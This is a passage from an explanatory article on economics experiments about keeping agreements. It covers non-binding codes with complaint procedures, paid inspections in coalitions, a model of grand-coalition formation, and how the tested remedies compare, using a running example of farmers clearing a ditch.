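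Prompting did not have the same effect as choosing. Gibbons and colleagues suspect that many of the prompted principles were less useful than the ones pairs came up with themselves. The principles may also have contributed little to the first pairs' success.

The drawback of a principle is that it leaves room for interpretation, as the conflict over prices illustrates. Under "Do whatever brings the most water", all four farmers should clear the buried stretch, but it is unclear whether the owner owes the others anything for their help. If Hart and Moore are right that people feel entitled to the best outcome an agreement allows, each farmer may answer that question in her own favour.

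### A code of conduct and a complaint

Members can also disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. MacLeod, Valle Lara and Zehnder (2020), in *Worker Empowerment and Subjective Evaluation*, studied such disagreements between employers and workers. The employer could not see how hard the worker chose to work. Neither saw the output, but each received a separate and sometimes misleading signal of it. The employer then decided whether to pay a bonus, and the worker could respond by paying to reduce the employer's earnings.

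Two fair-minded people can clash over a bonus because one thinks hard work deserves it and the other thinks only good results do. Even if both accept payment for results, they can clash because they judge the same result differently. Suppose the employer sees a poor result 20% of the time, and in 10% of those cases the worker sees a good one. They will then clash in 2% of all cases, although neither has broken the agreement.

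The researchers ran four experiments, each with and without the possibility of retaliation:

- When the players had no guidance, retaliation reduced total earnings. About half of the workers used it, but many did so as if effort alone deserved a bonus.
- Letting both sides announce their plans with ready-made messages did not help.
- Asking both sides to sign a non-binding code, under which the bonus depended on results, had very little effect. Nearly everyone signed, but most did not feel bound by the code.
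- In the last experiment, both sides signed the same code, but a worker who wanted to retaliate first had to file a complaint confirming that the employer had violated it. Retaliation then followed the code more closely, workers put in more effort, and total earnings were higher than without retaliation.

Nobody checked the complaints, and workers lost nothing by making a false one. Equals could therefore use the same procedure without appointing a judge. A farmer who wanted to punish a neighbour would first have to state which term the neighbour had broken. However, only workers could retaliate in the experiment. Among farmers, the accused could answer with a complaint of his own, and the procedure might then start a feud instead of preventing one. Someone also has to choose the right standard for the code, as the researchers did in the experiment.

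Signing a code had little effect compared with signing an oath, possibly because people could refuse the oath without penalty, while anyone who refused the code could not trade. Jacquemet and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people feel more committed to something they have done freely. The oath was also easier to keep, because honesty was in the signers' own interest.

### Joining an agreement is not the same as complying with it

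Some agreements take effect only if enough members join. This condition reassures people who fear acting alone and gives each a reason to join if the agreement would otherwise fail. But those who join still have to do the work.

Suppose the farmers in the ordinary public goods game agree that everyone who joins will contribute 20, provided enough of them join. The third column of the table assumes that members also pay for inspections, at a cost explained below.

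| Farmers who join | Each member's earnings if all members comply | After paying 5 for inspections | Earnings of a farmer who stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 11 | 36 |
| 3 | 24 | 19 | 44 |
| 4 | 32 | 27 | – |

Without an agreement each farmer earns 20, so joining is worthwhile only if at least three farmers join. If the rule sets the minimum at three and members always comply, an agreement among three farmers is stable. A member who left would end the agreement and earn 20 instead of 24, and the fourth farmer earns 44 outside but would earn only 32 inside. But if members can join and then stay at home, the rule gives them no reason to dig, because each of the three can earn 36 by staying at home while the other two dig.

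McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, note that most researchers studying such agreements assume that members comply. In their model, members pay an independent inspector who checks some of them at random and fines defectors. Suppose the fine is 24 and each unit a farmer pays makes an inspection 10 percentage points more likely. To cancel the gain of 12 from defecting, the chance of inspection must be 50%, so each member pays 5. Three members would then earn only 19 each, and the agreement is worthwhile only if all four join. In theory, the cost of inspections brings in the fourth farmer and increases total contributions.

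In the experiment, contributions were instead lower when members could defect and had to pay for enforcement than when the experimenters guaranteed compliance. Groups formed agreements less often because the agreements needed more members, and a significant number of members defected even though they would have earned more by complying.

The researchers then required everyone to join before an agreement could take effect. This rule made agreements more common and raised total contributions, probably because nobody could hope to benefit without joining. It did not make members more likely to comply. Such a rule also lets a single farmer stop the whole project by refusing to join.

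*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) shows how reaching an agreement differs from keeping one. In its model, players repeatedly sign and cancel agreements while considering what will happen later, as countries might when linking their carbon markets in stages. Heitzig proves that once the players reach an agreement covering everyone, they never leave it, even if one member could end it alone. They always reach it if there are only three players or if nobody cares much about the future. In other cases, it remains an open question whether groups might keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever.

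The proof covers only membership. Heitzig assumes that an agreement coordinates its members' actions as soon as they sign, so a member can leave but cannot stay and do less than promised. The model therefore doesn't cover a country that stays in the carbon market and quietly exceeds its cap, or a farmer who turns up but digs slowly.

### Which remedies have researchers compared?

Talk and peer punishment are the only remedies of these that several teams have tested against each other and in combination. DeCaro and colleagues did the same for voting and enforcement. The other experiments mostly compared versions of one remedy. Jacquemet and colleagues compared an oath with the wording of a promise, Gibbons and colleagues principles with rules, and McEvoy and colleagues different membership requirements. MacLeod and colleagues tested their signed code with and without a complaint procedure,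 in separate experiments.

None of these studies compared an oath with a fine, or a principle with a more modest agreement. Their results cannot be used to rank these methods either, because the games differed. The oath raised successful coordination by 22 percentage points in a game where cooperation was already profitable, while talk and fines were tested in games where players were strongly tempted to defect.

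The experiments on oaths, principles and codes also involved pairs, so they do not show how well these remedies work when several people must all do their part.
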